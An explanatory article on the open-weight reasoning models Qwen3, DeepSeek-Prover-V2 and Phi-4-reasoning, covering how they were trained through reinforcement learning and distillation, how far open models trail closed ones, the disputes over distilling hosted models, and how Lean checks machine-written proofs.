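# Open-weight reasoning models and the safety of running them locally

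## Open weights, reasoning models and local use

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the weights and run the model without an account with the developer or a connection to its servers. In the last days of April 2025, three companies released open-weight models: Qwen3 from the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Phi-4-reasoning from Microsoft. Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning are general language models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checks them.

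Some versions of these models run on a single personal computer, which makes them cheap and private to use. It also means that a company cannot apply the controls it has on its own servers, such as filtering requests or closing an account.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being next. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). Weights are also called parameters, and developers usually put the number of parameters in a model's name, so the "14B" in Qwen3-14B stands for 14 billion.

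A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The two mixture-of-experts models in the Qwen3 series have 128 experts and use 8 for each token. The larger, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is named for its 235 billion total weights and the 22 billion active for each token. The Qwen Team found that its mixture-of-experts models, with a fifth of the active weights, performed about as well as its dense models trained on the same data. This design reduces computation but does little to reduce storage, because the next token may be sent to any of the experts.

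Training begins with a long first phase, pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next token. For Qwen3 this took about 36 trillion tokens of text. Developers then use several methods to turn the result into something useful:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.
- Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.
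- Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely.

All three releases of April 2025 drew on all three methods, in different mixtures.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model can write more steps for harder problems, but each step adds tokens and so takes more computing time. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show that the "plus" version of their model is markedly more accurate in mathematics than the standard one but writes about one and a half times as many tokens. Qwen3 lets the user choose between a thinking mode and a mode that answers directly, and set a budget for the thinking.

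### Open weights, open source and hosting

Weights are the end product of training. Someone who has them can run the model, study its behaviour and fine-tune it, but cannot see which texts it was trained on or repeat the training. For that, the developer must also publish the training data and code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Few strong models are open source in this full sense.

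Developers use the terms "open-weight" and "open-source" more loosely. The Qwen Team applies both to Qwen3 in the same introduction, and Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) also call their model open-source in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. Both models are open, but the Qwen Team only describes the types of data in its 36 trillion training tokens and does not release the data.

The models' licences also differ. Qwen3 is released under Apache 2.0 and Phi-4-reasoning under the MIT licence, both standard software licences that permit commercial use and modification with few conditions. DeepSeek applies the MIT licence only to its code and releases the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models under its own licence. All of these licences set legal conditions, but nothing in the downloaded files enforces them.

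A hosted model is one that users can reach only through its operator's servers. With OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models, for example, the user sends text to the company and receives text back, and the weights never leave the company's machines. In local deployment, the model runs on hardware that the user controls.

"Open" describes how a developer released a model, while "local" describes where somebody runs it. When Alibaba (2025) announced Qwen3, it offered the weights for download and also put the models on its own chat website. Other companies host open models as well. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B* page, for instance, offers the large version of the prover as a service, which suits users without a machine big enough for 671 billion weights. A person who uses an open-weight model through such a service is in much the same position as a customer of a closed one, since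 the host can see the requests and refuse them. Unlike that customer, however, the person could download the weights and run the model without a host.

### The releases of April 2025

| Model | Maker | Release | Number of weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | Dense: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. Mixture of experts: 30 billion (3 billion active) and 235 billion (22 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |
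| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek | End of April 2025 | 7 billion and 671 billion | DeepSeek's own model licence |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 30 April 2025 | 14 billion | MIT |

Qwen3 is the broadest of these. The Qwen Team trained it on 119 languages and dialects and tested it on general knowledge, code, mathematics and the use of software tools. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Model Card* describes a narrower model, "designed and tested for math reasoning only", mainly in English, though Abdin and colleagues also report gains in coding, planning and following instructions. They made the model by fine-tuning Phi-4, an earlier Microsoft model, on reasoning generated by OpenAI's hosted model o3-mini.

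DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a specialized model that writes its proofs in Lean 4, the language of a proof assistant. The proof assistant checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap, so the user has to trust only the checker and the formal statement of the problem, not the model's reasoning. Ordinary reasoning models argue in natural language, where a vague or wrong step can still lead to a correct final answer.

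The three releases make a useful set because they cover two general reasoners and one specialist, and every family includes a version with 14 billion weights or fewer, a size that matters for local use. *Qwen 3 offers a case study* (Willison, 2025) contains an independent software developer's notes from the day of release. Willison judged that the two smallest Qwen3 models should run on an iPhone and that the 32-billion-weight version would fit on his Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, leaving room for other programs. Microsoft's card lists Ollama and llama.cpp, two free programs for running models at home, among the software that supports Phi-4-reasoning without further work.

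Small models of this generation were already strong in mathematics. Phi-4-reasoning scored 62.9 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, according to Microsoft's model card. DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, scored 70.4 per cent with 671 billion weights, and a 70-billion-weight model distilled from it scored 51.5. The exam is short, and Abdin and colleagues warn that repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, even when each is an average of five runs. Phi-4-reasoning's lead over the distilled model is 11.4 points, just above that range.

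### What has replaced them

Newer models have overtaken all three. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes Microsoft's continuation of the Phi line, a model that also takes images. OpenAI, which had kept its main models closed for years, released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion weights. DeepSeek has moved on to its V4 series, and Meta's recent open-weight model is Muse Glimmer.

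The strongest open models of mid-2026 were GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, two other Chinese companies. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider these models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools.) By contrast, the analysts say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but buyers do now compare open models with closed ones for paid work.

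Alibaba's own line has split. Its largest models have grown about tenfold in a year and a half. Qwen3.8, the flagship of August 2026, has 2.4 trillion weights (TechNode, *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters*, 2026). Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November with the same number of weights, but Alibaba did not publish them (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Stan presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but the research institute Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, a model of about a trillion weights from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's servers.

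Alibaba still publishes its smaller models. It made Qwen3.8-Flash available for download in late August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). It has also promised smaller versions of Qwen4 "soon", according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

"Open-weight model" now covers two different kinds of model. Flagships have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights and need a server with many specialised chips, so in practice companies, universities and hosting services run them. Smaller models have a few billion to a few tens of billions of weights, and an individual can run them at home. Qwen4-Max has about 170 times as many weights as Phi-4-reasoning. Claims about what "open models" can do are usually based on the flagships and do not apply to models that run on a laptop.

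### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. This is the most careful recent estimate of the gap. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

Epoch calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day, then looked back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The number of days between the two dates is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average over the period.

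Epoch's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on its test for catching up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index for each sample. It counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule is generous because an open model can pass with a lower score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so a rule of this kind can treat them as level. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

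Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a gap of four months looks like the low end of the plausible range.

Epoch AI points out two further reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than measured. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any index can show.

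A second, simpler measurement gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project with data from June 2026, uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each new open model, it finds when a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. This method measures the lag only on the day an open model appears, when it is smallest, whereas Epoch's average also counts the weeks until the next one.

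It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Epoch's previous estimate was three months, but that was an average over almost three years, from January 2023 to October 2025. The new estimate covers only five months, so a single strong release could shift it. The May figure also predates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, as well as newer closed models such as Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* overview gives longer lags for narrower tests from the autumn, with about seven months for a visual test with furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capability.

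All these figures are for flagship models. The same overview lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier models of a given time within a year or less. Newer scores are consistent with that. Epoch's table includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted form of a model with 35 billion weights, only slightly more than the one Willison expected to fit on his Mac. It scored 144.9 in February 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from the previous August. That is about a point below the July 2025 update of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model almost seven times its size. The margins of error are several points wide, and the caveat about private benchmarks applies to these scores too.

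## How Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning were trained to reason

Small models have gained on large ones partly by training on their output. Alibaba's Qwen Team used a long, multi-stage process to train two models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, to reason, then used them to train the other six in the series. Microsoft trained an existing 14-billion-weight model of its own on answers from OpenAI's hosted o3-mini. The Qwen Team's measurements suggest that passing on reasoning skill this way can take about a tenth as much computing as training it directly.

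### Pre-training

All eight Qwen3 models went through three stages of pre-training, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*:

- In the general stage, the models read over 30 trillion tokens in passages of up to 4,096 tokens.
- The reasoning stage added about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger share of science, code and reasoning problems.
- The long-context stage used hundreds of billions of tokens in passages of up to 32,768 tokens.

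Long passages matter for reasoning because the chain of thought has to fit in the same context window as the question. In tests on the AIME, Qwen3 could use up to 38,912 tokens per answer.

Older Qwen models produced part of Qwen3's training text. One that can read images extracted text from PDF-like documents, and another cleaned up the result. Others wrote textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The extracted text and the model-written text each came to trillions of tokens, so in a loose sense Qwen3 was learning from other models before its reasoning training began.

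### Learning to reason step by step

A pre-trained model continues text well but does not reliably work through a problem. The Qwen team trained its two largest Qwen3 models in four further stages: fine-tuning on long chains of thought, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuning to combine thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, and general reinforcement learning.

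For the fine-tuning, the team collected problems with verifiable answers from mathematics, code, logic and science. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to discard problems that were hard to check or that this model could solve without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team threw out solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed.

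The Qwen team deliberately kept Qwen3's initial set of reasoning examples small. The examples were meant to show the model what long reasoning looks like, leaving reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. For that stage, the team chose 3,995 new problems that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach.

### Group relative policy optimization

Both Qwen3 and the "plus" version of Phi-4-reasoning learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score relative to the rest of the group:

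advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

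The same calculation for other results shows how the method depends on the difficulty of the problem:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on what the model learns. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so the problems have to be hard but solvable.

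GRPO also limits how much the model changes in one step. For each token, the software divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that generated the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set range around 1 in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no additional gain.

The main weakness is coarse feedback. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about how to revise a failed attempt. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

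Even with coarse feedback, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent over 170 training steps. Such a large gain from fewer than 4,000 problems suggests that the model already had much of the ability and learned to use it more reliably.

### Thinking modes and budgets

After this stage the model reasoned at length about everything, which is slow and wasteful for simple requests. The team therefore fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without chains of thought. The model itself generated the examples with reasoning, so that the new training would not damage what it had learned.

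Qwen3 thinks by default. A user can turn thinking on or off by adding "/think" or "/no_think" to a message, and the model follows the most recent instruction. In the training examples without reasoning, the answer began with an empty thinking block, which is an opening marker followed directly by a closing one. The software that runs the model can prevent thinking by inserting this empty block itself.

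The thinking budget works in a similar way. When the chain of thought reaches the user's limit, the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence stating that time is limited and the model must answer now. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning. The team did not train the model to do this and reports that the ability emerged from combining the two modes. On four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, Qwen3-235B-A22B's scores rose smoothly as the budget grew. Both controls are in the software around the weights, so a user who runs the model locally sets them.

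The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using software tools. Fixed rules scored some answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored others by comparing them with a reference answer, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored the rest.

These two later stages made the models more useful but slightly worse at the hardest problems. Qwen3-32B's score on an internal test of tool use rose from 63.3 to 85.5, and its score on questions with false premises rose from 50.4 to 68.1. Its 2024 AIME score fell from 83.8 to 81.4, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The team suspected that broader training had weakened some of the model's specialized skills, and accepted this in exchange for the broader improvements.

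### Teaching the smaller Qwen3 models

The five smaller dense models and Qwen3-30B-A3B skipped the four stages. They learned by distillation, in two phases.

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written, here in both thinking and non-thinking mode. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and at each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token closer to those of the teacher, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference. For probability distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

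On-policy distillation gives the student model guidance at every token, while GRPO gives one score per answer. Distilling on-policy also corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never occur in text written by a better model.

To compare the methods, the Qwen Team took an 8-billion-weight model that had finished off-policy distillation and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and code. The last column gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

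| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on every test with about a tenth of the computing. It took 1,800 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing), compared with 17,920 hours for the other method. On one server with eight GPUs, that would be a little over nine days compared with about three months.

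The figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which also needed reinforcement learning. Distillation takes little compute once a strong model exists. The comparison also comes from one team and covers one model size, and a different reinforcement learning setup might have done better.

The team also concludes that distillation widens the range of problems a student model can solve and reinforcement learning does not, but the evidence for this is weaker. The team measured pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this unchanged at 90.0 per cent on the 2024 exam and 83.3 per cent on the 2025 exam, while distillation raised it to 93.3 and 86.7 per cent. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is one extra problem per exam.

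Distillation would take even less compute if a model could act as its own teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra information, such as a correct solution. Adhinarta and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen3 models and on Olmo 3. One of them, SDPO, had reportedly outperformed GRPO at coding in an evaluation that used the same problems for training and testing. When Adhinarta's team tested on separate problems, GRPO improved results by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points on three models, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

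In mathematics, the other method worked mainly because the teacher was in thinking mode and the student learned to imitate that behavior. Giving the teacher the solution barely changed its predictions. On this evidence, a model given the answers cannot yet replace a stronger teacher.

### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's training process for Phi-4-reasoning is shorter than Qwen3's and depends more on choosing the right examples. Abdin and colleagues started with Phi-4, which did not write long chains of thought, and fine-tuned it on more than 1.4 million prompts with answers from o3-mini. Most of the examples covered mathematics, science and code, and some covered safety.

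For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft's researchers looked for "teachable" prompts at the edge of Phi-4's ability, since a model gains little from problems it can already solve. Where a problem had no verified answer, they used a strong model's most common answer instead. They then measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4 itself, gave the same answer, and kept prompts that showed a clear gap between the two models. They also rewrote some problems to make the answers checkable, such as turning a request to prove that a triangle is isosceles into a question about the length of one side.

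Phi-4-reasoning learned the format of thinking early in training, but its accuracy kept improving long afterwards, so it seems to have learned more than the format. It also improved by 30 to 60 percentage points on planning and algorithmic puzzles that the training did not target.

This fine-tuning took 16 billion tokens, compared with 400 billion unique tokens for the underlying Phi-4, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*.

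Abdin and colleagues made the plus version by adding 90 steps of GRPO on 32 GPUs, using about 6,000 mathematics problems and generating eight answers to each. Their reward depends on length as well as correctness. A correct answer receives 1.0 if it has at most 25,600 tokens and less if it is longer, down to 0.5. A wrong answer receives between −1.0 and −0.5, with the heaviest penalty for very short answers. A smaller penalty discourages repetition.

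In a variation on the earlier example, two of eight answers are correct and of moderate length, three are wrong and long, and three are wrong and extremely short. Ignoring repetition, the advantages are about +1.67 for the correct answers, −0.24 for the long wrong ones and −0.87 for the short wrong ones. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers much more strongly than long ones, which helps explain why the plus version writes so much more than the standard one.

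The longer reasoning helped mainly in mathematics, the only subject in the reinforcement learning. The plus version scored about 15 points higher on the 2025 AIME and 5 points higher on a larger set of olympiad problems. On LiveCodeBench it scored 53.1, against 53.8 for the standard version. Longer reasoning did not raise overall accuracy in calendar planning, mazes or spatial puzzles either.

### Scores at the time of release

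These results show how much the thinking mode mattered and how well small models did, though newer models have long since surpassed them. The Qwen3 figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and the Phi figures from Abdin and colleagues.

| Model | AIME 2025, thinking | AIME 2025, no thinking | GPQA Diamond, thinking | GPQA Diamond, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.5 | 24.7 | 71.1 | 62.9 |
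| Qwen3-32B | 72.9 | 20.2 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4 | 23.3 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 19.1 | 55.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.1 | 2.6 | 27.9 | 22.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1 | – | 67.1 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0 | – | 69.3 | – |

The largest Qwen3 model with thinking off scored far lower on the AIME than the 4-billion-weight model with thinking on. Thinking improved science scores less, because many science questions require knowledge that reasoning can't supply. Model size also limits what distillation can achieve. The smallest model had the same kind of training as the larger ones but did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four answer choices per question.

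Small differences in the AIME columns mean little. The Phi team warns that averages of five runs can shift by 5 to 10 points for all the models it tested, including those from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Single runs vary even more. Over 50 runs of the 2025 exam, the 70-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored from 30 to 70 per cent. The Phi team reports an average of 51.5 for that model, while the Qwen Team reports 56.3.

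Both teams reduced the effect of chance on their scores by averaging many attempts, 50 runs for Phi and 64 samples per question for Qwen3. The 15-point gain of Phi-4-reasoning-plus is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Its 2024 AIME score is less reliable because the researchers chose the version of the model that did best on that exam.

### When thinking helps

Thinking made Qwen3 models worse at finding information in long texts, contrary to the usual assumption that more thinking takes longer but gives better answers. In 2025, the Qwen Team found that Qwen3-8B averaged 89.1 without thinking and 84.4 with it on RULER, which tests this skill. The other Qwen3 models tested also scored lower with thinking. The team guessed that retrieval needs little reasoning and that the extra text interferes with it.

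A more surprising exception is that thinking can make models read everyday language more literally. Someone who hears "some boys play" normally concludes that not all of them do, although "some" does not logically rule out "all". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models what a speaker meant by such sentences, keeping the weights fixed and changing only the amount of thinking. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. With Qwen3-8B, the share of ordinary readings fell by 28 percentage points for "some" and 36 for "or".

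The researchers also interrupted the models at different points in their reasoning. Qwen3-8B chose the ordinary reading of "some" more often with 128 tokens of thinking than with none, but less often by 1,024 tokens. The models tended to start with what people usually mean and then reject it as they reasoned further.

The effect of thinking depends on the model and the type of inference. Thinking improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. DeepSeek's V4 models moved towards the ordinary reading of "some" when they thought. A literal reading is sometimes what the user wants, for instance in a contract.

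*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes two ways to use more computing on a question besides thinking longer. A model can write many complete answers and choose among them, or search through partial solutions and drop the weak ones. A single long attempt is simple to run, but if it starts from a misconception, the model has to notice and correct this itself. Many attempts offer more chances of a right answer, but the right one still has to be identified. If that choice relies on an imperfect score, a larger pool can make the final answer worse, because it is more likely to contain a bad answer that scores well.

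With enough parallel attempts, the Phi models passed the baseline accuracy of their teacher, o3-mini, on the 2025 AIME. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore evaluate the whole system, including the prompt, the budget and the method of choosing an answer, and not just the weights. Developers of open models can test them at a few settings before release, but users can later use far more computing power on each question than the developers did.

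### What cheap distillation means for policy

Producing a strong reasoning model for the first time takes a lot of resources, but passing part of its skill to a small model takes far fewer. Regulations based on the computing power used to train a model may therefore cover the original model but not the small one.

Publishing a large model's weights also helps people train smaller models. Anyone with the weights can see the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which on-policy distillation needs. A flagship that only data centres can run can therefore be a good teacher for models that run at home. Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, so only Alibaba can make full use of it as a teacher.

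A hosted model exposes less than an open-weight one, but it can still be distilled. The Phi recipe needed only written answers from o3-mini. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, openly names o3-mini as the teacher and has continued the practice. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* describes how Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini to rewrite faulty answers in public datasets for its 2026 vision model.

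OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and both accuse Chinese companies of doing so. OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025 and repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale.

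DeepSeek had responded to the earlier charge in its 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to its pre-training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can hardly judge between these accounts because the American companies hold the usage logs and the Chinese companies hold the training data.

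The commercial complaint is understandable, because a competitor gets part of the benefit of an expensive model for the price of a subscription. The complaint is weaker on moral grounds, since AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

Stricter account controls would probably slow distillation rather than stop it. When Abdin and colleagues compared teacher models, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well as o3-mini at medium effort, and only o3-mini at high effort was consistently better. Blocking access to closed models would remove the strongest teachers, but open ones only a few months behind would remain available.

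## How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, training rewarded Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning for a correct final answer, but rewarded DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only when the Lean software accepted a complete proof. This test is stricter, but it can still fail if the formal statement or the software is faulty. Within days of the release, Lean users found that some of the published proofs did not prove anything.

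### A short proof in Lean

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a value of that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks a proof by checking that the value has the right type. Few people write these values by hand. Users normally write tactics, short commands that each solve an open goal or replace it with simpler ones (Kripner and Straka, *NanoProof*, 2026). The proof is finished when no goals remain. Tactics can draw on Mathlib, a library of about 255,000 proofs collected by Lean's users.

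The following theorem says that 2ab is never greater than a² + b² for real numbers a and b:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith
```

The line that begins with "theorem" states the claim, and the lines below it are the proof. Each "have" introduces an intermediate claim. The first is that (a − b)² is not negative, and "sq_nonneg" is Mathlib's name for that fact about squares. The second is the expansion of the square, which the tactic "ring" proves by algebra. The tactic "linarith" then derives the inequality from the two claims.

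A sketch of the same proof keeps the claims and omits the reasons:

```lean
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  sorry
```

The placeholder "sorry" makes Lean accept a claim without proof. Lean still checks that the sketch is well-formed and warns that the proof is unfinished.

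### From a sketch to a complete proof

General-purpose models of early 2025 could often plan a proof in English but struggled to write a complete one in Lean. Small specialized provers could finish short Lean proofs but failed on long ones. Ren and colleagues combined the two:

1. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, analyses the problem in English, divides the proof into steps and writes each step as a Lean claim ending in "sorry".
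2. Each claim becomes a small theorem of its own, with the earlier claims as assumptions. In the example above, a prover working on h₂ could use h₁.
3. A prover with 7 billion weights searches for a proof of each small theorem. The search takes many attempts, so a small model saves a lot of computing.
4. Once every claim has a proof, the proofs replace the placeholders and form a complete proof of the original theorem.

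The team then selected the problems that the small prover could not solve in one go but whose parts it had all solved. For each problem, they combined the complete Lean proof with the English reasoning DeepSeek-V3 had used to plan it. This produced only hundreds of examples, but each showed the whole process of turning an informal idea into a formal proof.

Most attempts at a hard theorem fail, and a failed attempt gives the prover no correct proof to learn from. The small theorems are easier, so the team also used them as training problems. They added each one to the training set in two versions, with and without the earlier claims as assumptions.

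A sketch can leave most of the difficulty in one claim. Ren and colleagues print the finished model's solution to a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem is to find all integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, and the only solutions are (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15). Of the four claims in the model's sketch, three are trivial (p is at least 2, q at least 3 and r at least 4) and the fourth is the theorem itself. The actual proof plan is in the English text, which shows that the quotient can only be 1, 2 or 3 and works through the cases. The final Lean proof follows that plan for about nine pages.

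The English text also wrongly states that, in the first case, pq + pr + qr is at least 4p + 4q + 4r. When p, q and r are 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 26 and the right side is 36. The Lean proof handles this case without using the claim. If the error had been in an ordinary model's answer, the reader would have had to notice it.

### Training with Lean's verdict

The first stage of training was expert iteration. The current prover tried the problems that earlier versions had failed to solve, Lean checked the attempts, and the accepted proofs were added to the data for fine-tuning the next version. At this stage the prover wrote Lean code without reasoning in English first, because that made each cycle faster.

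The team then fine-tuned the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on these direct proofs and the joined examples. Depending on the prompt, the resulting model either writes only Lean code (direct mode) or plans the proof in English before writing the code (reasoning mode).

The team then trained the model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used for Qwen3. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The team chose problems that were hard but solvable for the model.

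Early in this stage, the model's proofs often departed from its plan. The team therefore added a temporary consistency reward that penalized proofs that left out any of the planned claims. Ren and colleagues report that this raised accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

The 7B version is distilled from the large model. The team took its previous 7-billion-weight prover, extended the length of text the prover could handle from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, and fine-tuned it on proofs the large model wrote during reinforcement learning. The team then put the small model through the same reinforcement learning.

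### Results and numbers of attempts

MiniF2F is a set of 488 competition and textbook problems written in formal language, from school algebra to the IMO. DeepSeek used half of them in training and kept the other 244 for testing. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. For MiniF2F, the table gives the share of test problems with at least one accepted proof after a given number of attempts (pass@k). For PutnamBench, it gives the number of problems solved, out of 658, after 1,024 attempts.

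| Version and mode | Tokens per attempt | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@1,024 | pass@8,192 | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 443 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 23 |
| 671B, direct | 762 | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 16 |
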